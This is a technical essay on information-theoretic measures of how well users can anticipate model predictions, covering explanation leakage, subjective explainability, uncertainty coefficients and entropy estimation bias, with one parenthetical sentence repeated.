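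All these figures assume that the user makes perfect use of what they know, including the three weights. Someone who sees x₁ but doesn't know that the model multiplies it by 3 would gain less than the table shows. The formula assumes that all users reason perfectly about statistics and differ only in u, so it doesn't account for the disadvantage of the person in the flat-price example who doesn't know algebra.

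The user in Jung and Nardelli's test with the Helsinki photograph resembles the one in the last row, since both know only an average of the features. The algorithm is designed to get a value of u for each data point from the user, but in this test a formula supplies it and no person takes part. The paper gives no numerical results and refers readers to a Python notebook. The argument for the Lasso also requires the features to be only weakly correlated with each other and with u. That is probably not true here, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness and u is their average. The test shows how to set up the calculation, but it provides no evidence that the chosen pixels would help anyone.

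### The best explanation is the prediction

An explanation can remove all uncertainty about the prediction by simply stating it. If e = ŷ, the uncertainty after the explanation is zero, and I(e;ŷ|u) reaches its maximum, H(ŷ|u). "The bank refused your loan because the bank refused your loan" would therefore get the highest possible score on this measure. This is the simplest form of leakage, in which an explanation reveals the prediction instead of helping the user anticipate it.

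Jung and Nardelli avoid this by restricting the sender to a limited set of explanations e. They say that choosing this set involves a trade-off between how comprehensible the explanation is, how informative it is and how much computation it needs. In the Gaussian case, the set contains only the values of up to s features, so a sender who can show only x₂ cannot announce the prediction.

Whether such a restriction works depends on what else the message can carry. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and let the selector show just one pixel of each image. The second network then identified the digit with 96% accuracy, although one pixel contains nowhere near enough information to do so. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel, and the second network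 had learned the code because the two were trained together.

Tightening the limit on the number of features does little to stop a method from encoding the prediction in its choice of features. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can carry up to log₂ 784 = 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3. Choosing ten words from a 231-word review could carry about 56 bits, while the prediction is a single bit. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, a method that jointly trains the network that selects features and the network that predicts from them, and penalises every extra feature, will select at most one feature at its optimum. A penalty on length therefore favours encoding the prediction in the selection.

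They found a second fault with the same cause. Suppose a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. The selector can show the second network whichever of the two is better for each patient. The second network then infers the troponin result from which one it receives, so the selector never needs to show troponin, even though it matters for every patient.

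These findings do not invalidate the film-review experiment. The Mechanical Turk workers had not trained with the selector, so they could not have known a secret code, and neither could the original model when it classified the ten words. The words themselves must have conveyed the sentiment, but this does not show that the model had relied on them in its original prediction.

The Gaussian procedure is also safe from this kind of code because it fixes the set of features before it receives the data point, so the choice of features carries no information about the prediction. Jung and Nardelli do not mention this reason. Extending their method to choose different features for each data point, as L2X does, would remove this protection.

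To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues propose a check called EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator on inputs from which they have randomly deleted each feature with probability one half. Because the deletions don't depend on the input's content, the evaluator cannot learn a code and has to use the values of the remaining features. They then give it the features that the selector chose. If it cannot predict the label from them, the second network did not succeed by using their values.

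EVAL-X catches codes that depend on position, but an explanation's content can also leak the prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes fake explanations built from the predicted label alone. For each film review, the researchers looked up the model's prediction and picked words statistically typical of that label. With ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per review, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, too high for EVAL-X to flag the explanations as codes. If the model predicts "negative", such a method can highlight "awful" whether or not that word affected the prediction.

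So a restriction prevents only the leaks that its designer has foreseen, and it also has to be strict enough. In the three-feature example, a user who knows x₁ and may see two more features can calculate the prediction exactly. Because the prediction is continuous, the explanation would then be worth infinitely many bits. A model that estimates creditworthiness might have an older credit score among its features. If the new prediction closely follows the old score, the procedure will show the old score to almost everyone, which tells an applicant very little about why they were refused. Excluding that feature would be sensible, but no entropy calculation would lead to that decision. Someone has to decide which messages count as explanations before the measure can rank them.

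Another way to avoid rewarding leaks is to stop using the prediction as the target. *The Query Channel* (2026) instead measures how well an explainer can identify the set of features that matter to the model for a given input. The explainer hides parts of the input, records the model's responses and tries to identify the set. The measure is the probability that it gets the set wrong, so knowing only the prediction gives it no advantage. This approach requires that a true set exists and is small compared with the total number of features, and its formula doesn't include the user.

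### Other ways to count what gets across

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, use a simpler score for the same roles. A classifier makes a decision, an explainer sends a message about it, and a layperson tries to reproduce the decision from the message. The communication success rate is the fraction of cases in which the layperson succeeds. This rate is easy to interpret, but it includes successes the layperson could have achieved by guessing. If a bank approves 90% of applications, a layperson who receives blank messages and always answers "approved" succeeds 90% of the time, even though the mutual information between the messages and the decisions is zero.

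Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *A Theory of Diagnostic Interpretation in Supervised Classification*, measures the share of the initial uncertainty that communication removes:

(h − h′)/h,

where h is the entropy about a model's decisions beforehand and h′ is the entropy afterwards. Both parties are models. A known model A, which could represent a radiologist's way of deciding, sends images to a black-box model B and adjusts its own rule until it reproduces B's answers. A score of 1 means that A has learned everything about B's decisions, and 0 means that it has learned nothing.

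In his toy example, A and B disagree on 4 of 34 small black-and-white images. The initial entropy h is that of a coin that lands heads 4 times in 34, which is 0.52 bits. (The paper prints −0.52, which must be a slip, because this kind of entropy is never negative.) Once A corrects its rule for those four images, h′ is zero and the score is 1.

(The paper prints −0.52, which must be an error, because this kind of entropy is never negative.) Once A corrects its rule for those four images, h′ is zero and the score is 1.

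A share is easier to interpret than a number of bits, since 1.16 bits means little to a reader who doesn't know the initial uncertainty. But a share doesn't show how many bits the explanation removed. An explanation that removes the last 0.01 bits from an almost certain user scores 1, while one that removes 2 bits out of 3 scores 0.67. Mukhopadhyay's entropy also depends only on how predictable the disagreement is. If A disagrees with B on 90% of images at first and on 10% afterwards, h and h′ are both 0.469 bits and the score is zero, even though A now agrees with B far more often. Stating the prediction is still the best strategy, since A would score 1 if it stored B's answer to every possible image in a table.

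Mukhopadhyay did not intend the share for continuous predictions, and it does not work for them because it depends on the unit of measurement. In the three-feature example, a user who knows x₁ starts with a differential entropy of 3.21 bits, so the 1.16 bits from x₂ are 36% of it. With the same predictions expressed in a unit ten times as large, the initial entropy is −0.11 bits and the share is about −1,000%. The gain is 1.16 bits in either unit.

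Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification*, keep Mukhopadhyay's ratio but define the entropies differently. They leave human understanding out of the definition because they regard people's judgements as biased and want policy-makers to have an unbiased figure. Jung and Nardelli, by contrast, wanted to measure the differences between people. A score relative to another model is easier to reproduce, but it is informative about a radiologist only to the extent that model A reasons like one. Mukhopadhyay suggests studying whether the calculated values correlate with radiologists' perceptions.

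In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) measure an explanation's relevance, which is its mutual information with the input, and its informativeness, which is its mutual information with the output. Informativeness is the same criterion that Chen and colleagues use, and it does not include a user. Relevance could help expose leakage, because an explanation that only restates a three-way label can share at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits with the input, however long the input is.

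Zhu and Rudzicz tested the scores on pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The explanations were words that people had highlighted and short texts that a language model had written. To calculate the scores, they converted the texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, with three commercial or public systems. Relevance depended mostly on shared wording and similar meaning. For the written explanations, such overlap accounted for 57% of the variation in the relevance score with one embedding system and 60% with another.

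Informativeness was harder to interpret. With OpenAI's embedding, the estimates were about 0.003 nats for the highlighted words and −0.002 for the written explanations, out of a possible 1.1 nats for three equally common labels. But the language model had been given the correct label and told to justify it, and a reader could probably recover the label from many of its justifications. The near-zero values are therefore more likely to reflect the embedding and the estimator than the explanations. Relevance also varied with the embedding. For the same highlighted words, it was 3.41 nats with OpenAI's embedding and 0.06 with RoBERTa's.

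Unlike ordinary mutual information, the estimator for informativeness counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can extract, so an encrypted explanation would score lower than a plain one if those predictors could not decrypt it. Informativeness therefore reflects Grice's maxim of manner to a small extent, although the predictors in the experiment are computer programs, which may extract information from an explanation that is unclear to a person. Neither score reflects the maxim of quantity, so an explanation that reproduced the entire input would have the highest possible relevance and informativeness wherever the input determines the output.

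## Scoring a model by the uncertainty a user has left

Jung and Nardelli measured how much an explanation lowers H(ŷ|u). Zhang and colleagues left out the explanation and used H(ŷ|u) to score the model itself. They consider a model more explainable when the user is less uncertain about its predictions without any help.

### The definition

Zhang and colleagues begin with an informal demand: a model should give similar predictions for data points that the user considers similar. Data points with the same user signal count as similar. If the predictions for them vary a lot, the signal is a poor guide to the predictions and the conditional entropy is high. The formal score, which they call subjective explainability, is

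E(h|u) = C − H(h|u), with H(h|u) = −E{log p(ŷ|u)}.

Here p(ŷ|u) is the probability that a data point with the signal u gets the prediction ŷ, −log p(ŷ|u) is the surprise of that prediction, and E{…} is the average over all data points. H(h|u) is H(ŷ|u) written with the model in place of its prediction, and C is a constant. The formula doesn't include the true label, so a model that is always wrong can get an excellent score if its errors are easy to foresee.

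A more detailed signal can only lower H(ŷ|u) or leave it unchanged. A signal that identified every data point would give any classifier an entropy of zero.

The formula can conflict with the informal demand. Suppose that, for the days a user calls mild, one weather model predicts 5 or 25 degrees, equally often, and another predicts 13, 14, 15 or 16 degrees, equally often. The second model's predictions are much more similar, but their entropy is 2 bits, against 1 bit for the first model's. Entropy depends on how many different predictions occur and how often, not on how far apart they are. The conflict disappears if the predictions follow a bell curve, as Zhang and colleagues assume for linear regression, because the entropy then rises with the variance.

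The formula doesn't compare neighbouring signals either. If a user rates messages from 1 to 10, a model could accept every message rated 6, reject every message rated 7, and still have an entropy of zero.

### A message filter and two users

For example, a filter might flag 300 of 1,000 messages on a social network as offensive. A person who knows only this rate has H(ŷ) = 0.881 bits of uncertainty about whether the filter will flag a given message. User A looks for a keyword, which appears in 250 of the messages. User B doesn't know the vocabulary and notices only whether a message is a reply. Half of the messages are replies.

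| User and signal | Messages | Number flagged | Share flagged | Entropy within the group (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, keyword present | 250 | 225 | 90% | 0.469 |
| A, keyword absent | 750 | 75 | 10% | 0.469 |
| B, reply | 500 | 200 | 40% | 0.971 |
| B, not a reply | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.722 |

For A, both groups have the same entropy because 90% and 10% are equally far from 50%, so H(ŷ|u) is 0.469 bits. For B, it is the average of 0.971 and 0.722, which is 0.846 bits. The keyword removes nearly half of A's uncertainty, while B still has almost as much uncertainty as someone with no signal.

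The result depends on the messages as well as on the filter and the user. If only 200 of the 1,000 messages were replies, and the filter still flagged 40% of replies and 20% of other messages, B's entropy would drop to 0.772 bits.

These figures treat the counts as exact probabilities and apply to an ideal observer who knows how often the filter flags each kind of message. Entropy does not show whether a user's intuition is backwards, although Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as reflecting the discrepancy between the predictions and the user's intuition. If A expected the filter to flag only the messages without the keyword, A would be wrong 90% of the time, but H(ŷ|u) would still be 0.469 bits.

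### Why raw scores are not comparable

Turning these entropies into scores requires a value for C. Zhang and colleagues introduce C to keep the score from being negative and call its value meaningless. They set it to the entropy of the model that ordinary training produces, so this model scores zero. If the message filter is that model, C is 0.469 for user A and 0.846 for user B. E(h|u) is then zero for both, so the scores no longer show that A can anticipate the filter far better than B.

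Now suppose a developer retrains the filter separately for each user, and the entropy falls to 0.369 bits for A and 0.646 bits for B. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.2, although B is still much less certain than A. The same problem arises when comparing two kinds of model if each has its own zero. A decision tree and a neural network would both score zero after ordinary training, whatever their entropies.

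The difference between two scores is meaningful if the user, the messages and C are the same for both, because C cancels out. Otherwise it is better to report H(ŷ|u) itself, with the base of the logarithm.

### Uncertainty and correct guesses

Zhang and colleagues equate explainability with predictability, but the entropy does not measure how often the user could guess the prediction. For user A, the two seem consistent. A's best strategy is to guess "flagged" when the keyword is present and "not flagged" otherwise, which is right for 225 + 675 = 900 of the 1,000 messages.

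B's best strategy is to guess "not flagged" for both replies and other messages, because the filter flags fewer than half of each. This guess is correct for 300 + 400 = 700 messages, or 70%. A person with no signal could make the same guess and do equally well, yet B's signal provides 0.881 − 0.846 = 0.035 bits of information about the prediction.

Those 0.035 bits can be useful even though they don't change B's best guess. Knowing whether a message is a reply moves B's estimate of the chance of a flag from 30% to 40% if it is and 20% if it isn't. Both are below 50%, so B would still guess that the message isn't flagged. But B might want to read the flagged messages before the filter removes them, and have time for only 500 of the thousand. The 500 replies include 200 of the 300 flagged messages, while a random 500 would include about 150.

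Many measures of explanations count correct guesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines an explanation's utility as the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the probability without it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) instead divides people's accuracy at predicting an image classifier by a baseline accuracy. If we treat the user signal as the explanation, A gets 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 on the difference and 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 on the ratio. B gets 0 and 1, the values for an explanation that doesn't change accuracy.

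Entropy and accuracy can rank users in opposite orders. For example, a user C might sort the messages into three piles: 150 that are clearly offensive, 550 that are clearly fine and 300 that are borderline. If the filter flags all of the clearly offensive messages, none of the clearly fine ones and half of the borderline ones, C's best guess is right for 850 messages, fewer than A's 900. But C is certain about 700 messages and has 1 bit of uncertainty about each of the other 300, so H(ŷ|u) is 0.3 bits, well below A's 0.469. C knows which cases are uncertain, which is valuable if C can ask a colleague about the borderline messages, but doesn't help if C has to guess every time.

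### A filter that hardly flags anything

The score's central weakness is that a model can do well by nearly always making the same prediction. Suppose another filter flags only 10 messages in 1,000, and its rate is 1% whether or not a message contains A's keyword and whether or not it is a reply. Neither user's signal helps predict what this filter will do, so H(ŷ|u) = H(ŷ). But there is very little uncertainty to begin with, so both are only 0.081 bits.

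The 10-flag filter therefore counts as much more explainable to A than the 300-flag filter, even though A's keyword reveals a lot about the 300-flag filter and nothing about the 10-flag one. With the same values of C as before, the 10-flag filter scores 0.388 for A and 0.766 for B, while the 300-flag filter scores zero. A filter that never flagged anything would have an entropy of zero for every user, the lowest possible.

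The informal demand that similar data points get similar predictions has this problem too, so a better formula for it would not be enough. A model that always gives the same prediction meets this demand, because the demand does not require predictions to differ when the user sees a difference between data points.

The 10-flag filter's low entropy is an average, which hides how surprising its flags are. The average is low because the filter would seldom surprise anyone, and a person who always expected "not flagged" would be right 99% of the time. But every flag from this filter has a surprise of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, with or without the signal. When the 300-flag filter flags a message, the surprise for A is 0.152 bits if the keyword is present and 3.32 bits if it isn't, an average of 0.94 bits over the 300 flagged messages. People whose messages disappear are the ones most likely to want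 an explanation, and for them the 10-flag filter is far harder to anticipate.

### Three remedies

Zhang and colleagues weigh the entropy against risk when they train a model, and they point out that maximising explainability raises the risk. Reporting the risk beside the entropy often reveals a model whose output hardly varies. If 300 of the 1,000 messages are offensive, for example, the 10-flag filter misses at least 290 of them, so its entropy of 0.081 bits comes with an error rate of at least 29%.

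This works only if the near-constant predictions are wrong. If just 10 of the 1,000 messages are offensive and the filter flags exactly those, it makes no errors and its entropy is still 0.081 bits. Both numbers are excellent, even though the user's signal is useless for predicting which 10 messages the filter will flag. A pair of numbers also can't rank two models when one has lower risk and the other has lower entropy.

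Another option is to report the mutual information, H(ŷ) − H(ŷ|u), which measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty. It is correctly zero for the 10-flag filter, but it doesn't show how much uncertainty is left. If a filter flags 500 of the thousand messages, and a user's signal splits them into halves with 440 and 60 flagged messages, the mutual information is 0.471 bits, more than the 0.412 bits for A and the 300-flag filter. Yet this user is left with 0.529 bits of uncertainty, more than A's 0.469, and can guess right only 88% of the time. The mutual information is higher only because the predictions were more uncertain to begin with.

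Mutual information therefore favours models that use all their possible outputs equally often. *Parametric Information Maximization for Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) describes the same effect in training models that sort data into categories. With k categories, H(ŷ) equals log₂ k minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the categories are from being equally common. Maximising mutual information thus pushes a model towards categories of equal size, and the standard formula has no setting to control how hard it pushes. The paper adds a weight on H(ŷ) and estimates it from data. For a message filter, equal categories would mean flagging half of all messages, which is far too many if 1% are offensive. A user who could foresee all ten flags would gain only 0.081 bits.

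Dividing the mutual information by H(ŷ) corrects for this:

[H(ŷ) − H(ŷ|u)] / H(ŷ).

Statisticians call the result the uncertainty coefficient, which is the share of the uncertainty about the prediction that the signal removes. It has the same form as Mukhopadhyay's score for communication between two models. The coefficient is 0.47 for A, 0.04 for B and 0 for the 10-flag filter. It doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, so it is the same in bits and nats.

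| Filter and user | Uncertainty without the signal (bits) | Uncertainty left with the signal (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Uncertainty coefficient | Best guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300-flag filter, user A | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 | 0.47 | 90% |
| 300-flag filter, user B | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 70% |
| 10-flag filter, user A or B | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 | 99% |

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of ratio to methods that highlight important words in the text given to a language model. A label records which of two ways the model behaved, such as which of two passages it relied on. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about that label that the five strongest highlights explain.

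Like Mukhopadhyay's score, the coefficient doesn't show the number of bits removed, so a user who could foresee all ten flags of the 10-flag filter would get a perfect 1 for removing 0.081 bits. For a filter that never flags anything, the coefficient is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The coefficient also depends on direction, because the keyword and the flag don't remove the same share of uncertainty about each other. RDocumentation's *UncertCoef*, the manual page for a function that calculates the coefficient in the statistics language R, lists both directions and a symmetric version that combines them. For A, the symmetric version gives 0.49 instead of 0.47.

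It makes sense to report both H(ŷ) and H(ŷ|u), together with the risk, because readers can calculate the mutual information and the uncertainty coefficient from the two entropies. They could also see that the uncertainty about the 10-flag filter was just as low without the signal. If one kind of prediction matters most, such as a flag or a refused loan, it would also help to report the average surprise of that prediction.

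### Numeric predictions and their units

If the predictions are continuous, H(ŷ|u) is a differential entropy, and a developer can lower it just by scaling the predictions down. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) shows that multiplying a continuous quantity by a constant *a* adds log₂|*a*| bits to its entropy, so halving every prediction lowers H(ŷ|u) by one bit.

For example, suppose a model predicts each day's maximum temperature, and its predictions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8 degrees. For a user who has seen the temperature that morning, the remaining standard deviation is 4 degrees, and H(ŷ|u) = log₂(4√(2πe)) = 4.05 bits. Halving every output, so that a forecast of 20 degrees becomes 10, reduces the remaining standard deviation to 2 degrees and the entropy to 3.05 bits, so E(h|u) rises by one bit. But the forecasts are now much worse, and the model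 is no clearer than before, because anyone who can anticipate the halved outputs could have anticipated the originals by doubling.

A developer could repeat the halving without limit. After ten halvings, the entropy is −5.95 bits and the model predicts almost the same temperature every day, like a filter that never flags anything.

Zhang and colleagues' simplest regression shows how much depends on scale. It has one feature, ŷ = w₁x + w₀, and for Gaussian data its conditional entropy is

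H(h|u) = log|w₁| + log σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the feature for someone who knows u. (They leave out a constant of about 2.05 bits, so their values are not directly comparable with the 4.05 bits above.) Since σ depends on the data and the user, the developer can change only w₁. The only way to make this regression more explainable by their measure is therefore to shrink the weight, so that the predictions respond less to the feature. The mutual information between the prediction and the signal is the same for every weight except zero.

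Rounding the predictions doesn't solve the problem. It turns the differential entropy into ordinary entropy, which cannot be negative but depends on how finely one rounds. The original temperature forecasts have an entropy of about 4.05 bits when rounded to whole degrees and 5.05 bits when rounded to half degrees.

Mutual information is the most dependable of the three remedies because it does not change with the unit. In the temperature example, it is log₂(8/4) = 1 bit before and after the halving. Like Mukhopadhyay's score, the uncertainty coefficient fails for numeric predictions because its denominator depends on the unit. For Gaussian predictions, one can use the share of the variance the signal accounts for, which is 1 − 4²/8² = 0.75 at either scale.

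Reporting the risk helps expose halved forecasts, because their errors are larger. It does not help when someone expresses the same forecasts in a unit twice as large, which also lowers the entropy by one bit. An entropy for numeric predictions therefore needs a stated unit, and two entropies are comparable only if both models predict the same quantity in that unit.

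## Choosing the user signal and estimating the entropy

For the message filter, the user signal was already chosen and counts stood in for exact probabilities. Anyone measuring a real model has to decide what to record as u and then estimate H(ŷ|u) from a limited number of data points. A mistake in either step can produce an excellent score for a model whose predictions the user cannot anticipate at all. Zhang and colleagues say little about how to choose the signal because they consider it outside the scope of their method.

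### What to record

The signal has to vary between data points. A user's education or profession is the same for every message the user reads, so it does not reduce the uncertainty about the predictions. Such facts matter only by affecting how the user sees each message.

The easiest signal to collect is a feature that the user names. A moderator can list the words she considers signs of hate speech in a few minutes, and a program can then search for them in a million messages. For pictures of faces, Jung and Nardelli suggest a feature such as the spacing of the eyes. A named feature captures what users say they look at, which may differ from what they do look at, and it is often cruder than their view of the data point. A word list can't distinguish a message that uses an insult from one that quotes it to condemn it, although the moderator would see the difference at once. The entropy is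 then higher than it would be with a signal that recorded her full view.

Survey answers can capture such judgements. The moderator could rate every message from 1 to 10 for offensiveness, but at ten seconds per message a thousand ratings would take nearly three hours, and her standards might drift. The question also has to be about the data point. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), a study of whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether an explanation showed them "why the system thought what it did". That rating would make a poor u because it measures how convincing someone finds an explanation rather than which prediction they expect.

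A simple model of the user's expectations needs less of the user's time. The moderator might rate 200 messages, and an analyst could fit a small regression to her ratings and use it to predict the rest. The regression captures the regular patterns in her judgement but misses the exceptions. The danger is that the analyst skips the ratings and invents the user's expectations, as Jung and Nardelli did with the Helsinki photograph.

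Facial expressions and brain activity can be recorded without asking the user questions, but they mostly reflect effort and emotion. Guerdan, Raymond and Gunes (2021), in *Toward Affective XAI*, found that two facial movements and signs of arousal were more pronounced when participants failed to use explanations effectively. *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019) proposes using EEG signals of emotion and mental workload to measure how well explanations work. A frown may show that a message puzzles someone without showing whether they expect the filter to flag it. If frowns coincide with flags, H(ŷ|u) will be low even though the person did not anticipate the filter's decisions.

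The most direct signal is the user's guess at the model's output. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) measures people's understanding of an emotion-recognition system by how well their guesses match its outputs. Guesses take as long to collect as survey answers, and they don't record confidence, so a user who guesses "not flagged" could be 51% or 99% sure. The entropy is also the same whether the guesses are always right or always wrong, so anyone who collects guesses should report their accuracy as well.

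### Signals that contain the answer

If the user signal u is made from the true labels, the entropy becomes a measure of accuracy. Suppose u is the true label y, and a filter misclassifies 5% of offensive messages and 5% of all others. H(ŷ|u) is then 0.286 bits for every user, because u doesn't depend on the user. Reducing the error rate lowers the entropy, so a graph of risk against entropy would show nearly the same quantity on both axes. Adding random noise to the labels to imitate a less knowledgeable user doesn't solve this, because the signal still contains no information from a real user. Both published experiments with explainable empirical risk minimization derive their signals from the labels.

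A real user's signal may still correlate strongly with the labels, since a good moderator recognises offensive messages. This is harmless as long as the correlation comes from her judgement. A practical test is whether she could have supplied u for a message whose label nobody knew.

Using the model's outputs in the user signal is worse. A signal that reveals the prediction reduces the entropy to zero, which is the same leakage as an explanation that states the prediction. This can happen by accident, for instance if the moderator sees the filter's decision before she rates the message. It also happens if an analyst picks the keywords that best match the filter's decisions and attributes them to her. The moderator may study the filter's earlier decisions, because people learn from experience, but she has to give her signal for each message before she sees the decision on it.

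### One user or a group

Pooling the signals of several users can make a model look less predictable than it is for any of them. For example, a filter might flag half of all messages, while one user marks exactly those messages and another marks exactly the rest. Each user's signal determines the prediction, so both entropies are zero. If an analyst pools equal numbers of messages from the two users, only half of the marked messages are flagged, and the entropy is 1 bit. The pooled entropy is never below the average of the individual entropies, because knowing whose signal it is cannot increase the uncertainty on average.

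Calculating a separate entropy for each user is better unless the users are very similar. But each estimate then uses fewer data points, and small differences between users or groups may be impossible to confirm. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) calculated how serious this problem is in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, which appeared at ICLR 2026. They compare a generic model with a personalised one that also receives k yes-or-no attributes of each person, which define 2ᵏ groups. The test has to distinguish between two cases: every group gains at least ε from personalisation, or at least one group gains nothing.

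Such a test can find a gain that does not exist or miss one that does. Cornelis and colleagues average the two error probabilities, so that a coin toss scores 50%, and prove a limit that no test can beat in the worst case. To bring the error down to v when each person's result is simply right or wrong, equal groups must contain at least

m = ln(1 + 4 · 2ᵏ(1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people each. For one attribute, a gain of one percentage point and an error of 25%, that is about 11,000 people per group. For a gain of ten points it is 111. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee a reliable test, but below it no test can be reliable in every case.

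They applied the result to intensive-care records, predicting whether a patient would stay for more than three days. The personal attributes were age and race, and the test set contained 13,337 patients. For a minimum gain of 0.002, every possible test had an error of over 40%, for both accuracy and explanation quality. When the model predicted the length of stay as a number, the lower limit on the error was below 5% for accuracy but above 40% for sufficiency. Sufficiency had the largest apparent gain, so a large observed effect did not mean that the effect could be tested reliably.

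These experiments did not involve entropy, but Cornelis and colleagues point out that their limits apply to any score compared across groups. Average surprise is such a score. Suppose the difference in surprise between two models follows a bell curve across people, with a standard deviation of 1 bit. Their formula for this case requires at least 110 people in each of two groups for a difference of 0.1 bits, and about 2,750 for a difference of 0.02 bits. A thousand messages rated by one moderator still count as one person if the question is about moderators in general.

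### Counting, and why it flatters the model

If the signal and the prediction each have only a few possible values, the entropy can be estimated by counting. One groups the data points by signal, finds the share of each prediction in every group, calculates the entropy of those shares, and averages the entropies, weighting each by its group's size. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, call this the "plug-in" method and explain that its result is too low on average because chance variation in a small sample makes the shares look less even than the true probabilities.

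In the extreme case, 100 data points have 100 different signal values. Each group then contains a single prediction, so every entropy is zero and so is the average. This happens for any model, even one that predicts at random. A continuous signal such as an EEG recording will nearly always cause this problem unless someone first sorts its values into a few bins.

The table shows results for 100 data points and a model that predicts by tossing a fair coin, so the true value of H(ŷ|u) is 1 bit in every row.

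| Distinct signal values | Data points per value | Average counting estimate (bits) | Average after the Miller–Madow correction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.680 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.832 | 0.968 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.923 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

The Miller–Madow correction in the last column adds an estimate of the missing entropy,

Σ (Rᵤ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

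where N is the number of data points, Rᵤ is the number of different predictions that can occur with the signal value u, and the sum runs over the signal values. For the 1,000 messages and the keyword signal it comes to 0.001 bits, which is negligible.

Rᵤ is unknown, so people usually estimate it by counting the distinct predictions observed with each signal value. Ince and colleagues warn that this count tends to be too low. With one data point per signal value, the count is always 1, so the correction vanishes where the bias is largest. Setting Rᵤ to 2 instead, because the filter has two possible outputs, gives 0.72 bits for the first row. But it would give the same figure for a model whose predictions the signal determines completely, so the figure contains no information about the model.

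More elaborate corrections cannot make up for the missing data. Ince and colleagues describe a method that repeats the calculation on halves and quarters of the data and extrapolates to an infinite sample, but with 100 distinct signal values all of these results are zero too. Another approach adds imaginary observations to every count. With one extra observation of each output, a group with a single data point has shares of ⅔ and ⅓, and the estimate is 0.918 bits for any model. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) shows that badly chosen additions can make the estimate worse than plain counting.

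*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several corrections for estimates of mutual information. With plenty of repeated observations, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between runs. With few repeats, it produced estimates as low as −3.169 bits, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative. Three other corrections gave values that stayed close to the maximum, as the uncorrected estimate did. These values were just as useless, but an analyst could more easily miss the problem because they were plausible.

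It is safest to have many data points for each signal value. In a simulation by Ince and colleagues, the bias became negligible at about 32 data points for each possible output at each signal value. By that standard, a yes-or-no filter needs 64 messages per signal value, and a model with ten outputs needs 320. The bias matters more for the mutual information and the uncertainty coefficient, because the estimate of H(ŷ|u) is much too low while the estimate of H(ŷ), which uses all the data at once, is nearly right. With 100 distinct signal values, the coefficient is 1, its maximum.

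### Fitting a line to numeric predictions

For numeric predictions, the Gaussian estimator fits a straight line that predicts ŷ from u and measures the variance of what is left over. If s² is this residual variance, then

H(ŷ|u) ≈ ½ log₂(2πe s²).

Dividing the sum of squared residuals by N − 2 instead of N accounts for estimating the line's slope and intercept. Zhang and colleagues' version forces the line through the origin, which is correct only if ŷ and u both have mean zero.

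The formula is exact if ŷ and u follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Otherwise, given enough data, it overestimates the entropy, because a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance, and because a straight-line fit may leave variance that a curve would remove. The error can be very large. For example, a model of a building's energy use might predict high use on both cold and hot days, say ŷ = u², where u is the user's impression of how much warmer or colder than mild the day is, and follows a standard Gaussian distribution. A user who knows u can calculate the prediction exactly, but the best straight line is flat, so the residual variance is 2 and the estimate is 2.55 bits, the same as for a user whose signal carries no information about the prediction. A plot of ŷ against u would reveal the problem.

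### The loss of a trained predictor

A more general method trains a second model, q, to predict the first model's output from the user signal. q must give probabilities, such as an 85% chance of a flag. One trains q on some of the data points and averages its surprise, −log q(ŷ|u), over the others to get the held-out log-loss. The method works for any kind of signal, including free text, for which counting is unworkable.

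On new data points, the expected log-loss splits into two parts. Multiplying and dividing by the true probability p(ŷ|u) inside the logarithm gives

E[−log q(ŷ|u)] = E[−log p(ŷ|u)] + E[log (p(ŷ|u) / q(ŷ|u))]

= H(ŷ|u) + D(p‖q).

D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those of q, averaged over the signals. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q gives the true probabilities. The log-loss is therefore an upper bound on H(ŷ|u) in expectation, and a better predictor gives a tighter bound. In research on language, *Meaning to Form* (2019) bounds the entropy of words in the same way, and *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) notes that the gap between the bound and the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

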